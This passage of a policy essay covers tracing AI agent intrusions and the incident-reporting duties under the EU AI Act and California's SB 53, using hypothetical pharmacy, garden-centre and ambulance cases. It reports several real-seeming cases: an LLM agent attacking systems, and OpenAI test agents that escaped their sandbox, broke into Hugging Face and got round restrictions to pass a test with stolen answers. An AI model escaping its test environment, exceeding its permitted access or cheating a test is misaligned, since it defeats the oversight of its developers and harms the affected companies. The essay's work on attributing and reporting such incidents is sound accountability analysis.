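- The commands suited a reader that was itself a program. They put separators between results and cut long output to 30 or 40 lines.
- The intruder took passwords and names from one result and used them in its next command.

Clark accepts that a careful human programmer might format commands like this. The argument rests on everything appearing together in 113 seconds, in sessions from six network addresses. I find that convincing, but Sysdig had the text of the commands, which most victims lack. The analysis also attributes the commands only to "an LLM agent", without naming a model. The Chinese note could point to a Chinese-speaking operator, a Chinese model, or neither, since many models write Chinese.

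To identify the application, an investigator looks for things the agent had to use, such as an access token, an account on an outside service, or the name its software gave the website. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that Hugging Face could trace the attack only as far as an agent framework that seemed to come from security research. Hugging Face's later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, draws on logs the agent left on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), which intruders rarely leave behind.

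The application builder can usually look up the model and version. The best evidence is a request identifier, a code that the service attaches to each answer. Anthropic says that Claude on Microsoft's cloud returns two, one for each company's systems, and that support staff can use them to find the exact call. Names are less reliable because a customer can call its copy of the model anything. A log entry reading "my-claude-deployment", for example, doesn't show the version.

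The service sends a request identifier only to the software that made the call, so the victim never receives it. The builder has it only if someone saved it.

California requires frontier developers to publish a contact, so one should be easy to find, but the developer may be the wrong company to ask. On Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the host is the data processor and holds any prompts that still exist. For Claude on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic is the data processor and holds them. An outsider who doesn't know which arrangement applies should write to both the host and the developer.

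| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and database logs, with timestamps | When, from where and under which login | Affected business | As long as the business chose |
| Commands and tool results | AI or ordinary software; which application | Builder or deployer | Their choice; Anthropic advises at least 30 days |
| Request identifiers | The exact call, and so the model and version | Builder | Gone at once unless the application saves them |
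| Prompts and outputs of Fable models | What the agent was trying to do | Anthropic or the host | 30 days |
| Prompts and outputs of other Claude models, through the API | The same | Anthropic, if flagged | Up to two years if flagged; otherwise not kept by default |
| Flagged traffic of most OpenAI models on Bedrock | The same | AWS | Up to 30 days |

In the pharmacy example, the software company heard after 20 days and the developer after 30, which is when even the strongest models' logs expire. Anthropic keeps data longer if it is part of a safety investigation, so a warning could still save the evidence on day 25, but probably not on day 35.

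Even the developer's own records can be incomplete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the transcripts OpenAI provided had no timestamps for individual actions and that most had small gaps.

### A garden centre with only its server logs

Suppose a garden centre sells plants online. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, something logs in with a staff password that an employee once pasted into a public code repository. Within four minutes it changes 600 prices and deletes 140 listings. The owner finds out on Monday, when a customer buys an olive tree for £1. Her web server's log records the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page requested and the name of the visitor's software.

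The requests came from 11 different addresses, which suggests automation but doesn't show that AI was involved. (In the Sysdig case, the intruder spread 12 requests over 11 addresses in 22 seconds, which defeats any defence that watches one address at a time.) The visitor's response to an error is a better clue. One request failed because it lacked a field. Six seconds later the visitor opened the site's help page, and then it sent a corrected request. A simple script would have stopped or repeated the mistake. The owner can reasonably write "probably an AI agent", although a quick person with a good script could have done the same.

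A public register shows that the addresses belong to a cloud network. She can send the times and addresses to the network's abuse desk. The company may know which customer was using the addresses, but it may well refuse to tell her without a court order. That customer may also be a go-between.

She has no request identifier, so she cannot point anyone to the model's side of the exchange. She can offer details to search for: her web address, the exact times with their time zone, the stolen username and any text the agent wrote. The agent renamed one listing TEMP_OLIVE_CHECK_7 before deleting it, and that phrase probably exists nowhere else. The volunteers who followed the wiki agents from site to site relied on similar odd names.

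Whether anyone can run that search depends on the arrangement behind the agent:

- If the agent used Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic, Anthropic could search its outputs for 30 days.
- If it used the same model on Bedrock, AWS could search them and Anthropic could not.
- If a no-retention contract applied, only the application builder might have them.
- If the agent ran on downloaded weights, only the person responsible could look.

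She doesn't know which of these is true, so she would have to write to every large developer and host. If they all replied that they had found nothing, she still could not rule out any of their models. They might not search at all. Microsoft has a portal where people can report abuse of its OpenAI service, but the AWS, Google and Microsoft terms described above do not promise a search for someone who isn't a customer.

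If she spends the first two weeks suspecting a former employee, which would be my first guess too, she has about two more before the best evidence starts to disappear. Her web host may overwrite her own logs even sooner, so she should copy them on the Monday. Most likely she will restore a backup, change the password and never find out what happened.

### Identifiers, preserved records and customer checks

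*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by the research organisation GovAI on 18 September 2026, recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution and specifying what data frontier developers must preserve. It also recommends changes to the reporting rules.

A reliable identifier might be a signed label on every web request an agent makes. The label would contain a code that the website couldn't interpret but the developer or host could match to an account and a model. The website's owner would then have one company to contact.

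An identifying label would work best for agents whose operators have nothing to hide. The wiki's moderator could have looked one up and complained to OpenAI in June. Someone attacking a shop on purpose will remove the label, and an agent with full control of a computer can send requests without it. Operators could attach the label at the network gateway, outside the agent's control, but an agent that escapes through an unknown route, as OpenAI's did on the way to Hugging Face, may also bypass the gateway. I expect identifiers would help a lot with ordinary nuisances but much less with the worst cases.

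A permanent label would reduce privacy too, because websites could use it to track a person's agent across the internet. Issuers could mostly prevent this by changing the code often and keeping the key to themselves, but people would then have to trust the issuer. Websites would also have to record the label, and the operators of an old wiki may never update its software to do so.

Preserving data needs less cooperation, since the developer or host already handles the prompts. The strongest objection to preserving it is confidentiality. InfoQ (2026), reporting on Claude's European launch in Microsoft's cloud, quoted a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, bars Anthropic's models there because of how the service handles data.

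Anthropic's response is to restrict access to the retained conversations. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can also hold their own encryption keys. These precautions are sensible, but the customer still has to trust Anthropic to follow them, and a bank's lawyers may not be allowed to rely on that trust.

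Storing prompts costs very little. Current Claude models on Microsoft's cloud accept at most a million tokens (word fragments) per request, which is roughly four megabytes of text. A company that sent a thousand requests of that size every day would produce about 120 gigabytes in 30 days, which costs a few dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The main expense is security, because a month of everyone's prompts would be valuable to thieves.

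Companies could preserve less than the full text. For one of its own models, a Gemini version with looser cybersecurity limits, Google Cloud reserves the right to turn logged text into "anonymized shingles", fingerprints of short overlapping passages, which it uses to study patterns of abuse. The same method might let a company check whether its model had written TEMP_OLIVE_CHECK_7 without keeping a readable copy. A match would not show why the agent did it, but the owner would know whom to ask. I think the best available compromise for an outsider is for companies to keep fingerprints, account numbers and request identifiers for, say, a year, and full text for a month.

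Retaining records is more useful for accidents like the pharmacy's, where nobody is trying to avoid detection, than for catching criminals, who would move to services that keep no records or to open-weight models.

The third remedy is to verify the identity of customers who rent computing power. In a 2023 paper published by GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government should ensure that companies renting out computing power run "know your customer" checks, as banks do. If the garden centre's intruder had rented its servers, such checks would link the 11 addresses to a verified name, which the police or a court could request.

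Checks on cloud customers would burden every honest customer, and a criminal could evade them by using a front company or someone else's account. Checking only customers who use more than a set amount of computing power would spare small customers. But a threshold high enough to catch only the training of very capable models would miss most agents, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The checks also wouldn't reach a person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer. If that person's agent damages a shop, the police may eventually trace the internet connection, but no developer or model host will have a record of what the agent did.

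## Notifying the provider and the authorities in the EU

If the garden centre's owner traded in the EU and somehow found out whose model had changed her prices, the AI Act would still not require her to tell anyone. Among outsiders, the Act requires almost no one but deployers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents, and their duty does not begin until December 2027. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act relies on developers to find out what happened and tell the AI Office. Other people can complain, but the Act gives them little right to an answer.

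### What the deployer of a high-risk system must do

Article 26(5) of the Act sets separate rules for suspected risks and serious incidents. Suppose in March 2028 an ambulance service in Spain uses a new AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency, a use the Act lists as high-risk. On Monday a dispatcher notices that the system gives low priority to callers with strong accents. On Thursday one of those callers dies while waiting for an ambulance.

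Monday's discovery falls under the rule on suspected risks. If the service has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. The rule applies even if nobody has been harmed, so it covers many near misses. However, it covers only use that follows the instructions. If the service had used the system for a language that the manual rules out, a literal reading of the rule would not require it to notify anyone or pause its use.

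The main burden is having to stop using the system. The dispatchers must go back to ranking calls by hand on a suspicion alone, and Article 26(5) does not say how strong the suspicion has to be or when they may switch the system back on. A manager who is short of dispatchers therefore has a reason to dismiss Monday's discovery as a few odd cases.

Thursday's death falls under the rule on serious incidents, so the service must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant market surveillance authorities. The sentence on serious incidents does not require the service to stop using the system, but a system that has just contributed to a death will usually also present a risk, and the service would then have to switch it off.

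Telling the provider first makes sense because the provider can fix the system for every other ambulance service that uses it. But it also means that a company with an interest in a harmless explanation hears about the incident before the regulator does. The gap can be very short, because Article 26(5) doesn't require the deployer to wait for an answer. The service could email the provider at 9:00 and the regulator at 9:05.

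The Act does not define "immediately". The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets it as within 24 hours, but does not make clear whether this deadline applies to notifying the authority as well as the provider. Under the draft, a provider that has not answered within 24 hours also counts as out of reach, and its obligations under Article 73 pass to the deployer, adapted as necessary. The draft leaves a blank for other tests of when a provider is out of reach, and does not specify whether an automatic reply with a ticket number counts as an answer.

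If the ambulance service takes over the provider's obligations, the duty to report adds little, because the service already had to tell the authority. But it would also have to carry out the investigation and repairs that follow a report. It can hand over its call records and keep the system switched off, but it cannot find out why accents affected the ranking or retrain the model. The phrase "with the necessary changes" presumably excuses a deployer from obligations it cannot meet, though neither the Act nor the draft states this.

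The deployer might also have to leave the evidence unaltered. Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. Most IT departments would first try installing an update or restoring a backup, so a deployer standing in for the provider would be wise to notify the authority before doing either.

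The reporting duty does not cover the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This exception seems to protect the data without exempting the police from reporting. On that reading, if a face recognition system led to a wrongful arrest, the police force would have to report the incident but could withhold the case file. The provider might then know about the failure but lack the images needed to reproduce it.

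A deployer that ignores Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it would help to know whether 24 hours is really the limit. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so both 24-hour tests remain proposals.

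### Whose knowledge starts the provider's deadline

Once the provider of the dispatch system hears of the death, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires it to notify the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, under the draft guidance it notifies the authority where the deployer has its place of business. The provider must report a death immediately once it suspects that the system caused it, and has ten days at most. The limit is two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure and 15 for most other serious incidents. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, but according to the draft guidance only if the breach is also a serious incident. Providers may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later.

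The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's general product safety rules, which can include ordering a withdrawal or recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. The draft guidance is vague about what happens next, with only a single line on the Commission's role that mentions informing other authorities and an alert system. The seven-day limit therefore protects people in Spain better than it protects callers in Portugal whose ambulance service bought the same system.

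The Act refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", so it is unclear whose awareness starts the deadline. Suppose the ambulance service realises on 2 March that the system contributed to the death, but the provider learns of it only on 7 March. The ten days end on 12 March if the deployer's knowledge counts, and on 17 March if only the provider's does.

The later date seems the better reading. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase to say who may submit an incomplete report, and there it must mean a deployer that is itself reporting. The words "where applicable" therefore probably refer to a deployer that has stepped in for an unreachable provider. The earlier date would also have the odd result that, if the service said nothing for 11 days, the provider would miss its deadline before knowing about it.

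The earlier date fits the Act's words at least as well on a first reading, and it would give providers a strong reason to write prompt notification into their contracts. The draft guidance counts the two days for critical infrastructure from when the "provider/deployer" became aware, though it otherwise counts from when the provider did. A cautious provider would work to the earlier date until the Commission or a court settles the matter.

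On either reading, no deadline starts until someone connects the death with the ranking, and none will start if the ambulance service attributes the death to a busy night.

Article 73 requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on it, or if its AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one. Article 26(5) has no matching exception for deployers, so a hospital may have to tell an AI authority about an injury that the provider of its diagnostic system must report only under the medical device rules.

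### What applies in December 2026

Almost none of this is binding yet. EU Regulation 2026/1744, the July amendment, changed the timetable in Article 113 and postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to December 2027 and August 2028. Those sections contain the test for what counts as high-risk and the deployer's duties in Article 26. The recitals give two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

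Article 73 kept its date of 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. But the amended Article 111(2), read literally, releases providers of high-risk systems on sale today from Article 73 for now, with narrow exceptions. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date on, and every high-risk system on sale today is in that group. This makes it hard to sustain the argument that the legislators meant providers to start reporting in August 2026, before any system counts as high-risk. The support for that argument is that they moved a long list of other dates but not Article 73's, and that the recital explaining the delay mentions only the obligations in Chapter III.

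Article 111(2) will matter well beyond 2027. Suppose a software company first sells a recruitment system in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it. According to the recitals, one unit on the market before the deadline is enough, and later copies of the same type and model get the same treatment. An employer could therefore buy a copy in 2029, discover that it rejects applicants by ethnicity, and owe nobody a report under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. (The ambulance service's system has to be new for this reason.)

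How many systems are exempt in this way depends on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count, but adjusting a threshold probably would not. A provider that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has some reason to postpone an overhaul.

The amendment did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models (National Law Review), and formal enforcement of those rules began on 2 August 2026 (the law firm Reed Smith).

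| Provision | Who acts | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems must notify | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report to national authorities | Applies since 2 August 2026 on paper; probably binds no one yet |
| Article 75(1a) | Some of those providers must report to the AI Office instead | Same as Article 73 |
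| Article 55(1)(c) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report to the AI Office | Applies since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 85 | Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 89 | Downstream providers may complain about a model's developer | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 90 | The scientific panel may alert the AI Office | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

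### When the provider and the deployer report to different bodies

The July amendment also changed where some reports go. The AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of such systems send their serious incident reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

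National authorities remain responsible for some systems even if one company built every part of them. These include AI in regulated products, safety components of critical infrastructure, and certain systems that police, border agencies, banks and courts use. Emergency dispatch systems are not among them, so the ambulance service's system could fall under the AI Office.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these changes as stronger, centralised enforcement, which is accurate for providers but not for independent deployers. The AI Office's exclusive power covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. According to the recitals, other deployers remain under national supervision.

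If an American developer built the dispatch system on its own model and had its legal representative in Ireland, the death in Spain would, going by the text, produce two notifications. The ambulance service would notify the Spanish authority. The developer would notify the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. Here that would be the Irish authority, although the death occurred in Spain.

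Both notifications should eventually reach the Commission, because national authorities must notify it of serious incidents immediately and the AI Office is part of it. But the law does not explicitly require the AI Office to send the developer's explanation to Spain. The Spanish authority would have the call records, the AI Office would have the technical analysis, and the Irish authority would have a copy of a report about emergency calls in another country.

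If the Spanish authority suspects that the developer has broken the Act, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. A report from the developer starts a much shorter period, because Article 75(1a) carries over the seven-day limit for taking measures. In this case, at least, a prompt report from the developer would speed up the official response more than a prompt warning from the ambulance service would.

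The AI Office might itself be the "relevant" authority that Article 26(5) tells the deployer to inform, because it has the powers of a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises. The limit on its power over deployers is evidence against this reading, but no court has ruled on the question. The ambulance service could avoid the question by writing to both.

The ambulance service may not know that it should. If a separate software company had built the dispatch system on the same developer's model, the AI Office would have no role under Article 75(1a), and both reports would go to Spain. The service can hardly be expected to find out who owns its supplier's model on the same day as a death.

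### General-purpose models: the developer must look outside

For the most capable general-purpose models, the reporting duty is already in force. Under Article 55(1)(c), which the law firm act legal quotes in full, developers must report "possible corrective measures" as well as incidents, and must also report to national authorities where appropriate. The only deadline is "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice gives the details. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta declined to in July 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must show that it complies with Article 55 in some other way.

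Signatories promise to look for incidents outside their own systems. Commitment 9 lists police reports, social media posts, media reports, research papers and incident databases as sources. It also refers to a longer list of monitoring methods elsewhere in the Code, including anonymous reporting channels, incident report forms, bug bounties, and conversations with people the model affects. Developers can choose among these methods.

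Another of them is to watch software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that this method could have found the agents on the German wiki. That seems right, since four outside researchers later found them by searching likely websites. OpenAI also had an advantage over the researchers, because it could have searched for phrases from its own agents' transcripts. Still, a developer could follow the Code by monitoring large forums and never look at an abandoned wiki.

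Signatories to the Code will also open their own reporting channels to third parties. They will make it easier for third parties to report to the AI Office or a national authority by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". This helps, but signatories can only point to official channels that exist, and the Code does not oblige the AI Office to open one.

How soon a developer must make its first report after learning of its model's involvement depends on the harm:

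- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's part in it, the root cause, and what the developer has done or recommends that the authorities do. Developers keep the documentation for at least five years.

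An outsider's message can start these deadlines. A complaint such as "Your AI broke my shop" probably won't, because the developer can reasonably say it doesn't know whether its model was involved. A message with a request identifier, exact times and the text the agent wrote is much harder to dismiss. If the developer checks those details and finds a match, it has become aware on a date that both sides can prove. The garden centre's owner could not have supplied an identifier, but she did have the text "TEMP_OLIVE_CHECK_7".

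As Hennis observes, the term "near miss" does not appear in the Act, but the Code mentions near misses three times outside Commitment 9. Developers take them into account when identifying systemic risks. A near miss can also require a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report to the AI Office on a model's risks. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss indirectly, perhaps months later, but an outsider's report of one does not start any of the deadlines above.

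Article 55 also sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report, whereas a national authority that hears about a dangerous high-risk system must take measures within seven days. The model reported to the AI Office may be far more capable than that system.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

GovAI confirms that OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reported under the Act and the Code depends a good deal on luck.

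The kind of harm the agents did mattered. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible disruption. The Act's other two categories could apply, but neither fits easily. A lawyer could argue that the agents seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, or that exposing personal data would infringe EU rules that protect a fundamental right. The draft guidance's narrow interpretation of the rights category would weaken the personal data argument, although it was written for high-risk systems.

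The Code is easier to apply because its five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI knew by 20 July, or 21 July at the latest, that its models were responsible, so its first report under the Code was due around 25 July. But a serious cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The draft guidance acknowledges that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and leaves the meaning for general-purpose models to the Code and separate guidelines. A developer that had not signed the Code could reasonably argue that a voluntary document cannot add a fifth harm to the law.

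Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The agents behind the break-in were using two models, one of which was already on sale. If OpenAI had been testing only the unreleased one, it could have argued that the Act did not apply.

The exemption may not apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were in the real world by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. Commitment 9, moreover, covers incidents throughout a model's life. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside their test environment. A court could rule either way, and the answer matters a great deal because developers often run their most dangerous tests before release.

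After Google's disclosure about Gemini, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models leave their test environments. The Commission says its rules already provide the tools it needs.

Article 55 also does not say whether an incident has to affect anyone in the EU. A developer that sells its model in Europe might decide that an escape that harms only a company in Ohio does not concern the AI Office.

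On 7 September, three days after the outside researchers published their findings, the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki. It did not say when the report had arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. Hennis doubts that the incident met the legal threshold, since the agents hurt nobody and damaged little beyond a dormant website.

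Two explanations for why OpenAI filed are plausible. Hennis points to a passage in the Code under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow legal argument against filing would have looked bad. Both explanations suggest that publicity was at least part of the reason. OpenAI's willingness to report two cases that made headlines worldwide is weak evidence that it, or any other developer, would report a doubtful case that nobody else had found.

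According to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for additional information on recent incidents. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The request for the number of incidents suggests that the companies' reports were incomplete, though the Commission may also have been checking what it already knew.

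Checking what developers report is hard in any case. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. In an open letter in November, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Independent reports would help with verification, and outsiders are the obvious source.

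### Complaints, alerts and whistleblowing

An outsider who does not want to rely on the developer has four official routes, and each suits rather few people.

Article 85 is the route open to the most people, because any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. Since July, the law has also provided that the AI Office may start using its supervisory powers over an AI system in response to such a complaint. The pharmacy's patient, its employee and the garden centre's owner could all complain this way without having a contract with anyone.

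But a complainant has to allege an infringement, and people who have been harmed often don't know whether the company broke the law. The coding agent that deleted the pharmacy's orders may have complied with every rule that applied to it. Most of the detailed safety requirements are for high-risk systems and are not yet in force in December 2026, so there are fewer infringements to complain about. The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to investigate, but it handles them under its own procedures, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply.

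Article 89 lets downstream providers complain about the developer of a general-purpose model. In the pharmacy example, the software company could complain if it thought the developer had failed to meet its duties. It would have to name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, and say which provision it thought the developer had infringed and why it thought so. A software company can probably do that, although it might hesitate to complain about a supplier its product depends on. The pharmacy could not use Article 89, because it uses the agent without building anything on the model. Hosts that only run a model do not qualify either.

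Article 90 provides for alerts from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the board of member states' representatives.

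The public has no right to start this procedure, but anyone can send evidence to a panel member. This route could suit researchers like those who traced OpenAI's agents across old wikis, since they could describe a pattern that went beyond one website. A single night's incident at a garden centre is much less likely to qualify. The panel member must also persuade colleagues that the risk is serious enough, which will take time that a victim may not have.

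The AI Office also runs an online whistleblower tool, opened in November 2025, which is meant for people with a professional connection to a model's developer, such as current and former employees or contractors. They can report suspected breaches confidentially, and anonymously if they wish. The Act extends the protection of the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, but the directive covers only people who learned of a breach through their work.

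Some well-placed observers could still report through this channel. One is an engineer at a company that tests models for several developers, which is relevant to the incidents involving Irregular. A cloud company's employee who reviewed flagged prompts might also qualify, because the directive covers breaches at organisations that people deal with through their jobs. The wiki's moderator and the pharmacy's patient would not qualify. Like a complaint, a whistleblower's report concerns a breach of the law, but an incident can do a lot of damage without breaking the law.

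Most third parties need a place to report that an AI system seems to have done something harmful, without having to know whose system it was or which article it broke, and none of these routes quite provides one. A user can email any of these authorities, but the Act leaves it to the authority whether anyone reads the email in time.

### People and companies with no duty to tell anyone

Even after the postponed rules take effect, most people who notice AI incidents will have no duty under the Act to report them.

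Private users and affected parties have no duty to notify the provider or the authorities, even if they are the only ones who know about the harm. It would be odd to threaten an injured patient with a fine for not reporting it.

The pharmacy is a deployer, but its coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 26(5) would not apply to it. The same goes for most companies that use general-purpose agents for accounting, customer service or programming. If an agent deleted all their records, they would not have to report it to any authority under the AI Act. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider designed it to do, and a general-purpose agent can do serious damage in a task that the Act does not list as high-risk.

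A company can lose its exemption without noticing, because Article 25 makes it the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It then takes on all the duties in Article 73. This could happen to an employer whose IT department rebuilds a recruitment tool.

Most hosts also have no duty to notify the provider or the authorities, although they may hold the only records. From the same postponed dates, hosts that count as distributors of high-risk systems will have to warn both about risks. But the AI Act would not require AWS to tell the developer or the AI Office what its reviewers had seen.

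## Reporting to a US state or federal body

Under California law, the AWS reviewer could at least send a report to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the office to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start in 2027. Federal officials began demanding reports from developers in October 2026 but have paid much less attention to reports from anyone else.

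### What an outsider can send to Cal OES

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. The reporting section of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, does not define "a member of the public", but in ordinary English the phrase covers a patient, an online pharmacy, a hacked company and probably a cloud host. The section does not require whoever reports to live in California or to have been harmed.

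The portal must let people submit the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a frontier model.

Suppose the online pharmacy is in Sacramento, and its agent kept deleting orders after an engineer told it to stop. The pharmacy can give the date and describe what happened. It can also say that this was not internal use, because it bought the agent from a software company. But to explain why the incident qualifies for reporting, it has to argue that somebody lost control of a frontier model and that this put the patient in hospital.

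The pharmacy probably doesn't know whether the model is a frontier model, because that depends on how much computing power went into training it. Specialists have trouble telling too. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. The list has almost certainly grown since then, but the pharmacy would still have to guess.

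The pharmacy should report even if it is unsure of the category, and say what it is unsure of, since the reporting section sets no penalty for a member of the public who misjudges the category. The four required items do not include details that would help a developer find the exchange, such as a request identifier or an odd phrase the agent wrote, so the pharmacy would have to put those in the description.

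A cloud host could file a report in the same way, but its best evidence is often its customers' prompts, which its contracts may bar it from sharing.

### "Shall" for developers, "may" for everyone else

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" the reports that frontier developers submit and "may review" those from the public, so it could legally leave every public report unread. The reporting section sets no time limit for reviewing either kind of report.

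Cal OES has a reasonable case for this discretion. A public form about dangerous AI will attract hoaxes and minor complaints about chatbots, while only a few companies can file as frontier developers. But a first look at each report need not take much staff time. If the office received 2,000 public reports a year and spent 20 minutes on each, the total would be about 670 hours, or roughly four months of work for one person.

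A public report is most useful when the developer has not noticed the incident or has decided that it does not count. In both cases, Cal OES has only the public report and is not required to read it.

Cal OES does not have to pass on the pharmacy's report, even if somebody there reads it. The office and the state's Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section does not require anyone to tell the developer, so the developer's 15 days may never begin.

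LawAI adds that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. Its ability to respond to AI incidents is therefore limited, although it may pass a report to an agency that can respond. Developers must report imminent danger within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. An outsider who sees such danger should also call the police or emergency services first and fill in the form later.

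SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them with a records request. According to CalMatters, state lawmakers and the Governor will see companies' reports, but possibly with alleged trade secrets removed. Confidentiality should make the pharmacy more willing to admit that it lost several hundred orders, but it also means another pharmacy using the same agent won't learn of the danger from the report.

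The exemption may not protect every report sent through the portal. It applies to "a report of a critical safety incident", so someone could argue that a lesser incident falls outside it. Other exemptions might apply, but a company would be wise to leave customers' personal data out of its first message.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information from 1 January 2027, but does not require it to publish any figures before then. CalMatters expects the report to cover incidents reported by the public as well as by developers, but the statute requires only information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so the office could leave out any public reports it had not reviewed. Assessing whether the public channel works would require knowing how many public reports the office received and how many it reviewed, and the law does not require it to publish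 either figure for public reports alone.

Cal OES may also stop receiving developers' reports. It can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with SB 53 by following that standard, even if it does not require reports to California. The public portal would stay open, but Cal OES might have no developers' reports to compare with the public's.

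### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Arnold and Llerena, also writing for the Institute for Law & AI, compared the break-in with the four categories of critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

Three of the categories require actual harm. The break-in resembles two of them, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had escaped the limits OpenAI set for them. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

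That leaves the category for models that deceive their own developer, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena find the first, deception, arguable. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

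The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack in a controlled environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.

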